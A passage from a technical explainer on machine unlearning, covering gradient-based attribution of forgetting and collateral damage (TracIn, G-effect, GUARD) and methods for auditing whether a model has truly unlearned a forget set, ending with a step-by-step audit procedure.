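The step on C repaired the damage from the step on A and also produced half of the forgetting. Comparing the model before and after the run would show only the last column. In another run, a retain-set example could have a negative share for the unwanted query, which would mean the model was relearning the behaviour from the descent steps on that example.

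### Why short, logged runs suit the method

Pretraining has usually ended long before anyone complains about an output, so the developer must work from a few saved checkpoints. With an unlearning run, the developer knows the queries in advance and can record every batch, learning rate and set of weights. Unlearning runs are also short. For example, unlearning 5% of TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, involves 200 forget-set examples and can take about 60 steps. Saving a model with 7 billion weights at every step would take about 840 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

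A developer who computes the dot products during the run doesn't need to save the weights. In their work on Data Shapley, Wang and colleagues get the dot products from the same backward pass that computes the update, without building a separate gradient for each example. Ding and colleagues extended this technique to Adam. On GPT-2, their version ran at 95% of normal training speed and used almost no extra memory.

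Because the run is short, the developer can also test a score directly. If one document's score accounts for a large share of the damage, the developer can restore the original weights and repeat the 60 steps without that document. Doing the same for pretraining would take too much compute.

### Large ascent steps, momentum and Adam

The first-order estimate is reliable only for small steps. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) show that when a plain gradient step is taken on an example, the relative error in the estimated change to that example's own loss is at most $\tfrac12\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a curvature below 200, which they consider typical for image classifiers, the error is at most 1%.

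The bound is looser for a different query. If the two gradients have the same length and a cosine of 0.1, the bound is ten times as large, because the predicted change shrinks while the possible error does not. The problem gets worse as ascent continues, because ascent can make the gradients grow, whereas descent tends to shrink them. A's gradient, for example, grew from 0.9 to 0.99 after one step of ascent.

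Momentum creates a different problem, because each update also contains gradients from earlier batches. In a run that alternates between the two sets, a step on a retain-set batch still pushes the weights in the direction of the last ascent step, and the plain formula attributes that push to the wrong examples. With the common setting of 0.9 for Adam's running average, about 35% of an example's total push comes ten or more steps after its own batch, if nothing else changes, which is a long delay in a run of 60 steps.

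For Adam, the estimated rise in the query's loss at step $t$ is

$$-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,q)\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+c}.$$

Since $m_t$ is a weighted sum of past gradients, a developer can split this total among the examples by treating $v_t$ as fixed and crediting each example, at every later step, with what its gradient still contributes to $m_t$. Weight decay needs a separate entry because it changes the weights without using any example.

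### Comparing predicted and actual changes

The developer can check the estimates by measuring each query's loss after every step and comparing the change with the sum of the predicted terms. This takes only one extra evaluation per query at each step. In the two-weight example, the prediction for the step on A is about 2% too low.

If the error is large, a smaller learning rate usually helps. Chen and colleagues tested one version of their method on Llama-2-7B that chooses steps that should improve performance on the retained data, according to the first-order estimate. Performance got slightly worse instead, and a smaller learning rate fixed this. If the run is already over, the developer can evaluate the query's gradient halfway along each step instead of at its start. For the step on A this gives 0.184, which is exact because the loss in that model is quadratic. The estimate is still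 a sum over examples, so the shares remain well defined.

Influence estimates can add up to the correct total even when the estimates for individual examples are wrong, because two errors within a batch can cancel. Only a rerun without one of the examples would reveal these errors.

### The G-effect

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, used gradient dot products to compare whole unlearning methods. Their G-effect, short for gradient effect, is

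$$e_t=\nabla\mathcal{R}(w_t)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_u(w_t).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the objective an unlearning method minimises, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a performance measure for which lower is better, by default the average loss. A small gradient step on $\mathcal{L}_u$ lowers $\mathcal{R}$ by about $\eta e_t$, so a negative G-effect means performance gets worse. A good method should have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of at least zero on all other data.

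"Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives: A Gradient Perspective and Go Beyond" computed the G-effect at each step while unlearning 5% of TOFU from Llama-2-7B. For gradient ascent, the value on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000, and the value on the retained data fell on a similar scale. The worst damage came between steps 20 and 40. The effects accumulate, so values near zero later in the run did not mean that the model was recovering.

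They trace this collapse to the gradient of $\log p$, which is $\nabla p/p$. The factor $1/p$ grows as the probability $p$ of a token falls, so ascent concentrates on tokens the model has already forgotten. Their weighted gradient ascent counteracts this by multiplying each token's term by a power of $p$. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also gives an example less weight as its probability falls, and its G-effects were much smaller on both kinds of data.

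Preference optimisation, which trains the model to give a new answer to each question, made it forget the old answers only in the early steps. Later steps could help the model relearn them. Without extra training on the retained data, the G-effect on that data went negative for every objective.

The finished models mostly fit this pattern. The table gives extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of an answer as a prompt to reproduce the rest. These runs included a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on retained data close to the original ones.

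| Method | Retained data | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| NPO with a weight for each token | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Preference optimisation left the forget set easier to extract than before, as its G-effect had suggested. However, the values can't be read as changes in loss, because the G-effect assumes plain gradient steps, while Wang and colleagues used AdamW by default and clipped the gradient norm. The sign and timing of the G-effect are therefore more informative than its size.

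Wang and colleagues also computed the G-effect for individual forget-set examples at steps 5, 10 and 15. NPO tended to give high weights to examples that did little damage, though these often contributed little to the forgetting too. Some examples with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 did a lot of damage. Each of these G-effect values is a single term of the shares defined above. Wang and colleagues did not add them up over the run or test what happens without the most damaging examples.

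### When forgetting must cost something

Let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be the average gradients of the forget and retain sets. Plain ascent raises the retain loss when $g_F \cdot g_R$ is positive, but a different step might achieve the same forgetting with less damage. Chen and colleagues calculate the step that raises the retain loss as little as possible while raising the forget loss by at least $Q$ and moving the weights by at most $R$.

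With $\kappa=g_F\cdot g_R$, the answer has three regimes. If $\kappa$ is sufficiently negative, ordinary descent on the retain set already raises the forget loss by $Q$. Otherwise the lowest possible change in the retain loss is

$$\frac{\kappa Q}{\|g_F\|^2}-\|g_\perp\|\sqrt{R^2-\frac{Q^2}{\|g_F\|^2}},$$

where $g_\perp$ is the part of $g_R$ at right angles to $g_F$. The first term is the price of the required forgetting. The second is the improvement available from spending the rest of the movement in a direction that leaves the forget loss alone. For gradients of fixed length, the total never falls as $\kappa$ rises. It becomes positive, so that some damage is unavoidable, when

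$$\kappa>\|g_R\|\sqrt{\|g_F\|^2-\frac{Q^2}{R^2}}.$$

Suppose both gradients have length 1, so that $\kappa$ is their cosine, and take the paper's usual settings of $R=\eta$ and $Q=0.5\eta$. Damage is then unavoidable only when the cosine is above 0.87. At a cosine of 0.5, the best step lowers the retain loss by $0.5\eta$, while a plain ascent step that produces the same amount of forgetting raises it by $0.25\eta$. Much of the damage from gradient ascent therefore comes from the choice of step rather than from the data.

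Gradient surgery, which *UNO* describes and builds on, is a simpler way to avoid the conflict. It removes the part of $g_F$ that lies along $g_R$ before taking the ascent step. In the two-weight model, with the query to keep as the retained data, surgery changes A's gradient from $(-0.9,0)$ to $(-0.45,-0.45)$. The ascent step then raises the unwanted query's loss to 2.184, as before, and leaves the other query's loss at 0.32. This result depends on the two queries' gradients being at right angles. In tests on image generators, surgery could still ruin the model if the learning rate wasn't carefully tuned. It also protects only the average loss on the retained data, so some retained examples can get worse while others improve.

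To test their measure, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and built forget sets that ranged from images of a single class to a random mixture of all classes. Across five levels of mixing, $\kappa$ correlated with the share of mixed images at 0.994 for one version of their method and 0.986 for the other. As this share rose, every method they tested achieved less. With Llama-2-7B, the average $\kappa$ was 0.00061 when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set and 0.00040 when it did not. In the CIFAR-10 runs, $\kappa$ also rose as unlearning went on, leaving fewer steps that could serve both aims.

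The limit applies to one small step taken to raise the forget loss. Proper unlearning would not require pushing that loss above the retrained reference model's, so any damage from doing so is unnecessary.

### Which forget-set examples do the damage

Niu and colleagues come closest to attributing the damage to individual forget-set examples, because their method, GUARD, gives less weight to examples whose gradients align with the average retain gradient. When they combined GUARD with NPO on TOFU, the damage fell without the model forgetting less. Word overlap with the correct answers on the forget set fell slightly, from 35.2 to 33.8 out of 100.

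They also compared GUARD with other ways to set the weights, measuring the performance lost on the retain set as a percentage of the performance lost on the forget set. The figure was 14.3% for GUARD, 19.1% for an approximate influence function and 26.5% for the similarity of the texts' embeddings. This is good evidence that the dot product identifies examples whose ascent steps harm performance on the retain set. Their analysis of a single step shows that the benefit grows with the variance of the scores, so weighting examples differently gains nothing if they all conflict equally with the retain set.

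GUARD computes its scores once, before the first step, while TracIn would recompute them throughout the run. The difference could matter a great deal. If training has fully minimised the average loss, the gradients of the training examples add up to zero, so the forget and retain gradients point in opposite directions. A small first ascent step on the forget loss then improves the retain loss. Damage appears only after the weights have moved, so scores computed from the starting weights would not reflect it. Fine-tuned language models seldom reach such a minimum, and GUARD's theory assumes that the dot product is positive at the start. Even so, the conflict between forgetting and retaining can change during the run.

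### Which retained examples suffer

An average over the retain set can hide severe damage to a few examples. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compare unlearned and retrained models one example at a time. For linear regression with one deleted example $x_F$, they prove that the expected loss gradient ascent adds on a retained example $x$ is proportional to $(x\cdot x_F)^2$, apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. When they made a digit classifier forget the nines, the classes closest to nine in its internal representations lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

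The square shows what a first-order score can miss. A retained example's prediction error may be positive or negative, so ascent's first-order effects on retained loss tend to cancel over many examples. The second-order effect is always harmful, so it does not cancel. A sum over many small steps captures most of it because each step uses new gradients, but a single score from the starting weights does not.

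Language models show a similar pattern. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), the unlearned model's answers on retained examples shared less wording with the original model's answers when the examples' representations were closer to the forget set. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that damage fell with distance from the forget set but did not disappear. The best predictors of damage compared the forget set with the evaluation texts, such as the distance between their average representations. Properties of the forget set alone were less predictive. The queries for measuring damage should therefore include close neighbours of the forget set as well as a random sample of ordinary tasks.

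### Small subsets of the forget set

If a few examples cause most of the forgetting and others cause most of the damage, a developer could drop the second group. *UPCORE* (2025) applies this idea using the model's internal representations. Forget sets with more varied representations caused more damage, so the method removes outliers from each set before unlearning.

Pal and colleagues found that a random 5% of a forget set can be enough, and they also tried choosing the 5% more carefully. One of their rankings used the length of each example's gradient on the unlearning objective. The square of that length is a single term of self-influence. The score in the next table is 100 minus the percentage of hazardous biology questions that the model answered correctly after unlearning with RMU, so 75 corresponds to guessing.

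| Forget set | Score |
|---|---|
| Full set | 69.5 |
| Random 5% | 72.0 ± 1.8 |
| Longest gradients, 5% | 72.6 |
| Closest to or furthest from the cluster centre, 5% | 73.8 |
| Most strongly memorised, 5% | 69.5 |

The cluster ranking used each text's distance from the centre of its group of similar texts. None of the three rankings beat random choice by more than the variation between random samples. When examples are this interchangeable, an example can have a large share without being necessary. In plain gradient ascent, an example late in the run may also have a large share only because the gradients have grown by then.

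None of these studies adds up TracIn scores over the steps of an unlearning run, so the evidence for per-example shares is indirect. To test the shares directly, a developer could log one run and rank the forget-set examples by how much forgetting each produced per unit of damage. The developer would then unlearn the top half, the bottom half and a random half from separate copies of the original model, stopping each run at the same loss on the unwanted queries. If unlearning the top half caused at least as much damage as unlearning the random half, the shares would be no use for choosing what to unlearn.

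## Auditing a model after unlearning

An unlearning audit checks whether the forget set still affects the model after unlearning. The auditor may be the developer, a regulator or the person who asked for the deletion. In each case, the model passes if it behaves like a reference model retrained without the forget set. That reference model may still get many of the forget-set examples right.

Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, express this standard as a number. They take several statistics $M_k$, such as accuracy on the forget set and accuracy on test data, and measure each one for the unlearned weights $w_u$ and the reference weights $w_r$. The discrepancy is the weighted sum of the gaps:

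$$\sum_k c_k\,\big|M_k(w_u)-M_k(w_r)\big|.$$

The gaps count in both directions, so a model can fail by forgetting too much.

### Accuracy on the forget set

Wu and colleagues prove that low accuracy on the forget set, a common measure of success, is the wrong target when the developer deletes examples at random. Suppose all the data are independent draws from one source. The reference model's weights depend only on the retain set, so deleted examples are equivalent to new ones for that model. Its expected loss and accuracy on the forget set therefore equal those on new data.

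Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this result. They deleted a random 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and compared retraining with several methods, including SalUn, which updates only the weights most closely tied to the forget set.

| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test data | Average discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 94.75% | 100.00% | 94.35% | – |
| SalUn | 99.10% | 99.93% | 94.16% | 2.30 |
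| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 99.74% | 99.84% | 93.82% | 3.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 20.02% | 20.35% | 20.39% | 64.79 |

Gradient ascent wrecked the whole classifier, so it has by far the lowest accuracy on the forget set and is by far the furthest from the reference. An auditor who looked only at forget-set accuracy would rank it first.

A developer could also game that column. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2024) points out that when the forget set is a whole class, setting the class's bias in the last layer to minus infinity reduces accuracy on that class to 0%. This change leaves intact everything the earlier layers learned about the class.

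The proof covers only random deletion. A forget set chosen with influence scores is not a random sample, and the reference model may do much worse on it than on test data. The auditor then can't use test accuracy as the target and has to measure or estimate the reference model's accuracy on the forget set.

### An influence-based method that failed

Wu and colleagues used this standard to test deep perturbation learning, which slightly alters training images in directions computed from influence functions. The method was designed to improve ordinary training, and they tested whether a short round of training on the altered images could also delete a forget set.

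To pass, the method had to keep accuracy at or above 99% on the retain set and 93.5% on test data, and come closer to the reference than a competing method, AMUN. It failed on CIFAR-10 with all three random seeds. In the detailed comparison on one seed, even the best version, picked with hindsight, classified 100% of the forget set correctly, compared with 94.58% for the reference. Its average discrepancy was 4.37, compared with 3.94 for AMUN and 1.75 for SalUn. Its test accuracy was slightly above the reference's, so a check of general usefulness would not have revealed the failure.

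This is weak evidence against influence scores in general. The method needs the inverse Hessian, and the released code's 20-iteration approximation was far from converged. The direction after 80 iterations had a cosine of only 0.219 with the direction after 20. Wu and colleagues did not test TracIn, and they accept that an accurate influence direction might do better.

Their checks of the software found that the code computed its changes on cropped, flipped and rescaled images but applied them to the originals. Its changes to the labels were too small for the computer's number format to register, so the labels stayed the same. On a second dataset, Tiny ImageNet, the original model got 57.59% of validation images right with the preprocessing it was trained on and 12.28% with the evaluation code's preprocessing. An auditor who measured only the unlearned model with that code could have mistaken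 the loss of accuracy for forgetting.

### Why rescoring the unlearned model misleads

An obvious way to use TracIn in an audit is to recompute the dot product between a forgotten example and the query at the unlearned weights, and to treat a lower score as a sign of forgetting. The two-weight model shows why this fails. Here are the scores of A before unlearning, after one ascent step on A, and in the model retrained without A:

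| | Original | After ascent on A | Retrained without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.01, −0.1) | (0, −0.1) |
| Gradient of A | (−0.9, 0) | (−0.99, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Gradient of the query | (−2, −2) | (−2.09, −2.09) | (−2.1, −2.1) |
| Dot product | 1.8 | 2.07 | 2.1 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The dot product rises as the model approaches the reference, and it is highest in the model that never trained on A. This is because it estimates how much a small training step on A, taken from the current weights, would lower the query's loss, and a model that has forgotten A has more to learn from it. The score therefore doesn't measure how A affected the model in past training, which is what the auditor wants to know. The gradient cosine doesn't help either, since unlearning doesn't change it in this model.

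A score of zero can be just as misleading. Suppose the model trains on A alone until it fits A exactly, with weights $(1, 0)$. A's gradient is then zero, and so is its score for every query, although the model learned everything from A. An auditor who took zero as proof of removal would pass this model before any unlearning had happened. Language models have the same problem with tokens they predict with near certainty, because the gradients for those tokens are close to zero.

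Reversing the rule and looking for a high score doesn't work either. A second ascent step on A raises the dot product to 2.38, above the reference's 2.1, because the model has forgotten too much.

The auditor also cannot use TracInCP over the training checkpoints to check whether unlearning worked. Those checkpoints were saved before the unlearning run, so the score is the same whether the run succeeded, failed or never took place.

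### Comparisons that could work

A rescored value becomes informative when the auditor has something to compare it with. Let $\bar s_F(w)$ be the average dot product between the forget set and the query at weights $w$. The most direct comparison is with the reference:

$$\bar s_F(w_u)-\bar s_F(w_r).$$

In the two-weight model, this difference is −0.30 before unlearning, −0.03 after one ascent step and 0.28 after two. The sign shows whether the model has forgotten too little (negative) or too much (positive). For a real network, the auditor would need to retrain several models without the forget set, using different seeds, to measure how much the score varies among them.

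If the auditor has a reference model, comparing the two models' outputs directly is simpler than comparing their influence scores. The scores add an estimate of how fast each model would relearn the behaviour, but only over the first small training step. If two models give the same answers but one has larger gradient dot products between the forget set and the query, a small step of training on the forget set should restore more of the behaviour in that model.

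Another comparison needs no retraining. Let $C$ be a set of control examples from the same source as the training data, on which the model never trained. The auditor computes the gap

$$\bar s_F(w_u)-\bar s_C(w_u).$$

If the forget set is a random sample, Wu and colleagues' argument about loss also applies to the gap between the forget set's influence scores and the controls'. The reference model's weights depend on neither group, so the expected gap is zero, provided the auditor chose the query without looking at either group. In the original model, the forget set's scores tend to be closer to zero than the controls' because training has shrunk the forget set's gradients. Unlearning should close the gap, and too much gradient ascent should reverse it.

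Held-out controls are useful only for comparing groups of examples. An exact copy of a training example that the model never trained on has the same gradient as that example at any weights, so an auditor can't tell the two apart from any score at the final weights. A zero gap between the forget set and the controls also doesn't prove that unlearning worked, since a model with random weights would have one too. If the developer chose the forget set by influence, random controls are a poor match. The auditor could run the same search on held-out examples, but the groups may still differ because the model before unlearning had trained on only one of them.

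### Untouched data that still support the behaviour

Sometimes the forget behaviour survives because other training data also taught it. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines the aim of data unlearning as removing only the forget set's marginal information, meaning what it added beyond the retain set. If a request covers only one of two copies of the same data, the forget set added nothing, so leaving the model unchanged would be perfect unlearning by this definition.

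An auditor can look for such data by scoring the retain set against the query at the training checkpoints. High-scoring examples probably helped to build the behaviour, and the unlearning run left them untouched. If the request was to remove the whole behaviour and not just particular records, these examples suggest that the forget set was incomplete.

Scores at the unlearned weights can forecast the effect of further training. Suppose that after the ascent step on A, the developer continues training and the next example is a second copy of A from the retain set. The dot product is 2.07, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 should lower the query's loss by 0.207. The actual drop is 0.202, which is more than the ascent step had added. An auditor who finds retain-set examples with high scores at the final weights can warn the developer that further training may bring the behaviour back.

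### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

When retraining is too expensive, data attribution can be used to estimate what the reference would do. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts an output from the list of examples in the training set. Each example $z$ gets a coefficient $\beta_z(x)$ for its effect on the output for input $x$. The predicted output of the retrained model is the original model's output minus the forget set's coefficients:

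$$\hat f(x)=f(w,x)-\sum_{z\in F}\beta_z(x).$$

For almost all inputs, these predictions closely matched the outputs of actually retrained models on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The method was designed for unlearning and fine-tunes the original model towards the predicted outputs, but an auditor could use the same predictions as targets. If the developer has already used them to unlearn, the audit needs separate predictions, or it will repeat the developer's errors.

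Targets for individual examples matter because the reference model's loss varies between examples. Georgiev and colleagues tracked an unlearning method called SCRUB and found that different examples reached their targets at different times and then went past them. The average loss over the forget set could match its target even when most examples missed theirs. Their own measure, KLoM, therefore calculates, for each input, how far apart the distributions of margins are in 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models. The margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class.

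TracIn suggests a cheaper version of the prediction, which adds the forget set's scores to the original model's loss:

$$\hat\ell(q)=\ell(w,q)+\sum_{z\in F}\text{TracIn}(z,q).$$

In the two-weight model trained on A and C, the formula predicts $2+0.2=2.2$ for removing A, and the true value is 2.205. But it fails when the training data has two copies of A. The loss then ends at 0.5, and the first copy accounts for 0.8 of the drop, so the formula predicts a loss of about 1.3 after removing that copy. The true value is 0.5, so an auditor relying on the formula would fail a perfectly unlearned model. The attribution methods that need less compute also had low linear datamodeling scores on GPT-2, which is another reason to check such predictions against some real retraining.

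Fitting a datamodel requires the full training data and the resources to train many models. Georgiev and colleagues do not count this work in their comparisons because a developer does it once and can reuse the coefficients for many unlearning requests. For a large language model, fitting a datamodel even once may be impossible.

### Attribution scores on generated text

Another kind of audit uses only the model's output. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model as a classifier to estimate the probability that a text derives from a given owner's data. The paper's unlearning method, DareU, uses reinforcement learning to lower this attribution score for the forget set's owners.

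Unlike a high loss, a low attribution score seems to favour a sensible wrong answer over gibberish. In one example, models were asked which book by an invented author most reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The original model names the right book, and its answer has an attribution score of 0.9998. A model retrained without the forget set makes up another title and scores 0.0061, while a collapsed model that only repeats the word "keen" scores 0.2824.

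The averages over the whole forget set are less reassuring. In this table, word overlap is measured against the correct answers, and the retrained reference scores 0.381.

| Model | Attribution score | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.738 | 0.908 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.164 | 0.286 |
| DareU | 0.324 | 0.407 |
| SCRN, which uses second derivatives | 0.743 | 0.292 |

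Gradient ascent destroyed the model and got the best attribution score. SCRN lowered the word overlap below the reference's, but its attribution score did not fall. The comparison includes no average score for the retrained model. DareU's word overlap was closest to the reference's, but its attribution score was well above zero, the value Lu and colleagues treat as ideal.

The classifier uses only the text of an answer, so identical answers get identical scores whether the model learned the facts from the forget set, learned them elsewhere or guessed. Training the classifier requires the training data labelled by owner, but after that the auditor only needs to query the model.

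The auditor should also use a classifier that played no part in the unlearning. When DareU trained against one classifier, that classifier's score fell from 0.738 to 0.324, but the score from a method that hides watermarks in the training text fell only from 0.854 to 0.703. Lu and colleagues caution that a low attribution score may not certify unlearning, and recommend verifying the unlearning by other means.

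### Membership inference

Auditors often count an example as forgotten if a membership inference attack can't distinguish it from examples the model never saw. Simpler versions of the attack need only the examples being tested and the model's outputs. The strongest versions also require training many comparison models.

A membership inference attack can fail for reasons other than successful unlearning. Georgiev and colleagues note that a model reduced to random guessing would pass U-LiRA, one of the strictest tests of this kind, because such a model treats forgotten and unseen examples alike. Many attacks rely on a model being more confident about its training examples, and *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* argues that recalibrating the last layer's confidence can hide this difference without any unlearning.

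An attack can also succeed against a model that never saw the forget set. On TOFU, Lu and colleagues measured how often an attack ranked a forget-set example above a held-out one, and the rate was 0.997 for Llama-2-7B retrained without the forget set. The attack was probably detecting a difference between the two sets of text. An auditor who expected a rate of 0.5 would have rejected this retrained model, even though it is the reference for successful unlearning.

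Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, add a more basic objection. An attack learns to separate training examples from unseen ones, and the auditor then applies it to unlearned examples, which the model has trained on and then been pushed away from. Nothing guarantees that these look like unseen examples inside the model. Their alternative compares the distributions of internal features. Let $\mathcal F_m$, $\mathcal F_n$ and $\mathcal F_u$ be the features of retained, unseen and unlearned examples. They find the proportion $\rho$ that best fits

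$$\mathcal F_u\approx(1-\rho)\,\mathcal F_m+\rho\,\mathcal F_n,$$

and read it as the degree of forgetting. Resampling the unlearned examples gives a range for the estimate. The method trains no comparison models, and it beat every attack-based method in their experiments. But it requires access to the model's internals, and its formula has trouble with their own objection. If unlearned examples occupy a region unlike either of the other groups, no mixture of those groups describes them, and a model that has forgotten too much could still come out near $\rho=1$.

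### Comparing the model before and after

Some audits study what the unlearning run changed. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *TAPE*, let the person who requested deletion query the model before and after the run and subtract the outputs. A second network then tries to reconstruct the deleted examples from the difference. To train it, they need many instances of what unlearning does to a model, and they simulate these with a first-order influence estimate:

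$$w'=w+\frac{1}{n-|F|}\sum_{z\in F}\nabla\ell(w,z).$$

The unlearning update is a small gradient ascent step, so its first-order effect on the loss for any query is a sum of the same dot products that TracIn uses.

After 20 CIFAR-10 images were unlearned, their reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.973 with the originals. On STL-10, another image collection, the similarity was only 0.174. Reconstruction also got worse as more examples were deleted, and when a copy of a deleted image stayed in the retain set. A weak signal may be correct when a copy remains, because a model retrained without the deleted image would also hardly differ from the original model.

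The auditor needs the deleted examples, access to both versions of the model and the original weights for the simulation. The method can catch a provider that did nothing. *TruVRF* (2024) has a similar aim and compares how sensitive the two versions are to the class that should have been removed. It was right more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of clothing images. Neither method measures how much of the deleted data's influence remains, so a large change between versions could still leave much of it in place, or could go well beyond the reference.

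TAPE also shows the weakness of an older approach, in which users plant marked examples that create a backdoor and check that unlearning removes it. In one unlearning run on MNIST, the backdoor stopped working while the model still classified about 80% of the genuine deleted images correctly, much the same as for test images. The effect of the marked examples disappeared quickly, but this was little evidence of whether the genuine ones had been unlearned.

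### Auditing the algorithm

A single model can't show whether an unlearning method satisfies the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition of unlearning, because the definition concerns the distribution of models that the method produces. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) therefore test the method over many runs. In each run, they train a model on the retain set and a random half of a pool of candidate examples, then unlearn that half. The auditor inspects the unlearned model and guesses which candidates it was trained on. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be right half the time. If they are right more often, a theorem uses the excess to compute a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ that holds with 95% confidence, for the case $\delta=0$.

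On CIFAR-100, with a random forget set, the bound on $\varepsilon$ was 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set and 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by the same fine-tuning. An $\varepsilon$ of 79.5 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than $10^{34}$, which is no meaningful protection. An accuracy check would have shown only a modest problem, because the ascent method's accuracy was 59% on the forget set and 54% on test data. A Hessian-based method did worst, at 142.5, because its proof assumes a convex loss and a neural network's loss is not convex.

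Two methods with proofs that do apply had bounds close to zero. But a low bound is much weaker evidence than a high one, because it can mean either that the unlearning worked or that the attack was too weak. The attack may have been too weak for one of these methods, since the bound stayed near zero even when the proven guarantee was as loose as $\varepsilon=100{,}000$. Gradient ascent's bound of 0.17 on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays has the same two possible explanations.

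This audit requires the initial weights, the order of the data and enough computing power to repeat training and unlearning dozens of times. For the methods without proofs, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 runs to calibrate the guesses and 10 to test them. So many runs are feasible for small networks and short fine-tuning runs, but not for pretraining a large model.

### What an influence audit requires

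| Item | Purpose | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | Gradients of the deleted examples | The developer, or the requester for their own data |
| Retain set | Search for other sources of the behaviour | The developer |
| Training checkpoints and learning rates | Scores for past contributions | The developer, if it kept them |
| Batch order and optimiser state | Step-by-step scores | The developer, if it logged them |
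| Weights before and after unlearning | Rescoring and comparison of outputs | The developer, or anyone if it published both |
| Held-out examples | Controls | The developer, if it set them aside before training |
| Retrained reference | The standard itself | Anyone with the retain set, the training code and enough compute |

Outsiders can seldom run an influence audit without the developer's help, because they need the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Some research models, such as Pythia and OLMo, are exceptions because their developers released both. For most commercial models, a regulator would have to demand this material or send an auditor into the company.

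TracIn appears to be untested as an unlearning audit. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, divides them into behavioural checks, which query the model, and parametric checks, which compare its weights with those of a reference model. TAPE comes closest to a gradient-based test, but it uses first-order influence to simulate unlearning, not to measure what remains afterwards.

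It would be practical to test proposed audit scores directly on a small model. A researcher could prepare models in known states: the original, several retrained references, some that had forgotten too little or too much, and some with only their outputs suppressed. The researcher would then check whether each score ranks these models by their true distance from the references. Until somebody does this, an auditor should use influence scores to decide where to look and base the verdict on other evidence.

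### A procedure for auditors

1. Write down the claim before measuring anything. It should name the forget set, the reference model, the queries and the largest acceptable difference. If the request concerns a behaviour, the reference must leave out all the data that taught it. This step supports no conclusion about the model, but it stops the developer from choosing a convenient standard afterwards.

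2. Run the evaluation code on the original model and confirm that it reproduces the known accuracy. Then check that the weights and outputs changed during the unlearning run. The auditor can now say that the developer altered the model and that the measurements are sound.

3. Train several references with different seeds, if possible. When the behaviour came from fine-tuning, this may be cheap. Retraining Llama-2-7B on TOFU took Lu and colleagues about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 8 minutes for DareU. Compare outputs example by example on the forget set, the retain set and new data. If the unlearned model falls within the spread of the references, the auditor can say that it matches retraining on these queries.

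4. If retraining is out of reach, compare the forget set with matched controls, using membership inference and the gap in gradient scores. A clear difference on a random forget set is good evidence that a trace of the training remains or that the unlearning overshot. If there is no difference, the auditor can say only that these tests found no trace. Predictions from data attribution can supply approximate targets, with an error that the auditor has estimated by retraining a smaller model.

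5. Score the retain set against the queries at the training checkpoints and read the top examples. These are candidates for other sources of the behaviour. To call them causes, the auditor has to remove them and retrain.

6. Rephrase the queries, then fine-tune the unlearned model and a reference briefly on the same small dataset. If the behaviour returns faster in the unlearned model, unlearning suppressed at least part of it without removing it. If both models relearn at the same rate, the auditor can rule out that particular shortcut to recovery.

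7. To judge the unlearning method as well as the model, repeat training and unlearning with random forget sets. A high lower bound on $\varepsilon$ refutes any stronger guarantee that the developer has claimed. A low bound leaves the guarantee standing but unproved, and only a mathematical proof whose assumptions hold for the actual model can establish it.
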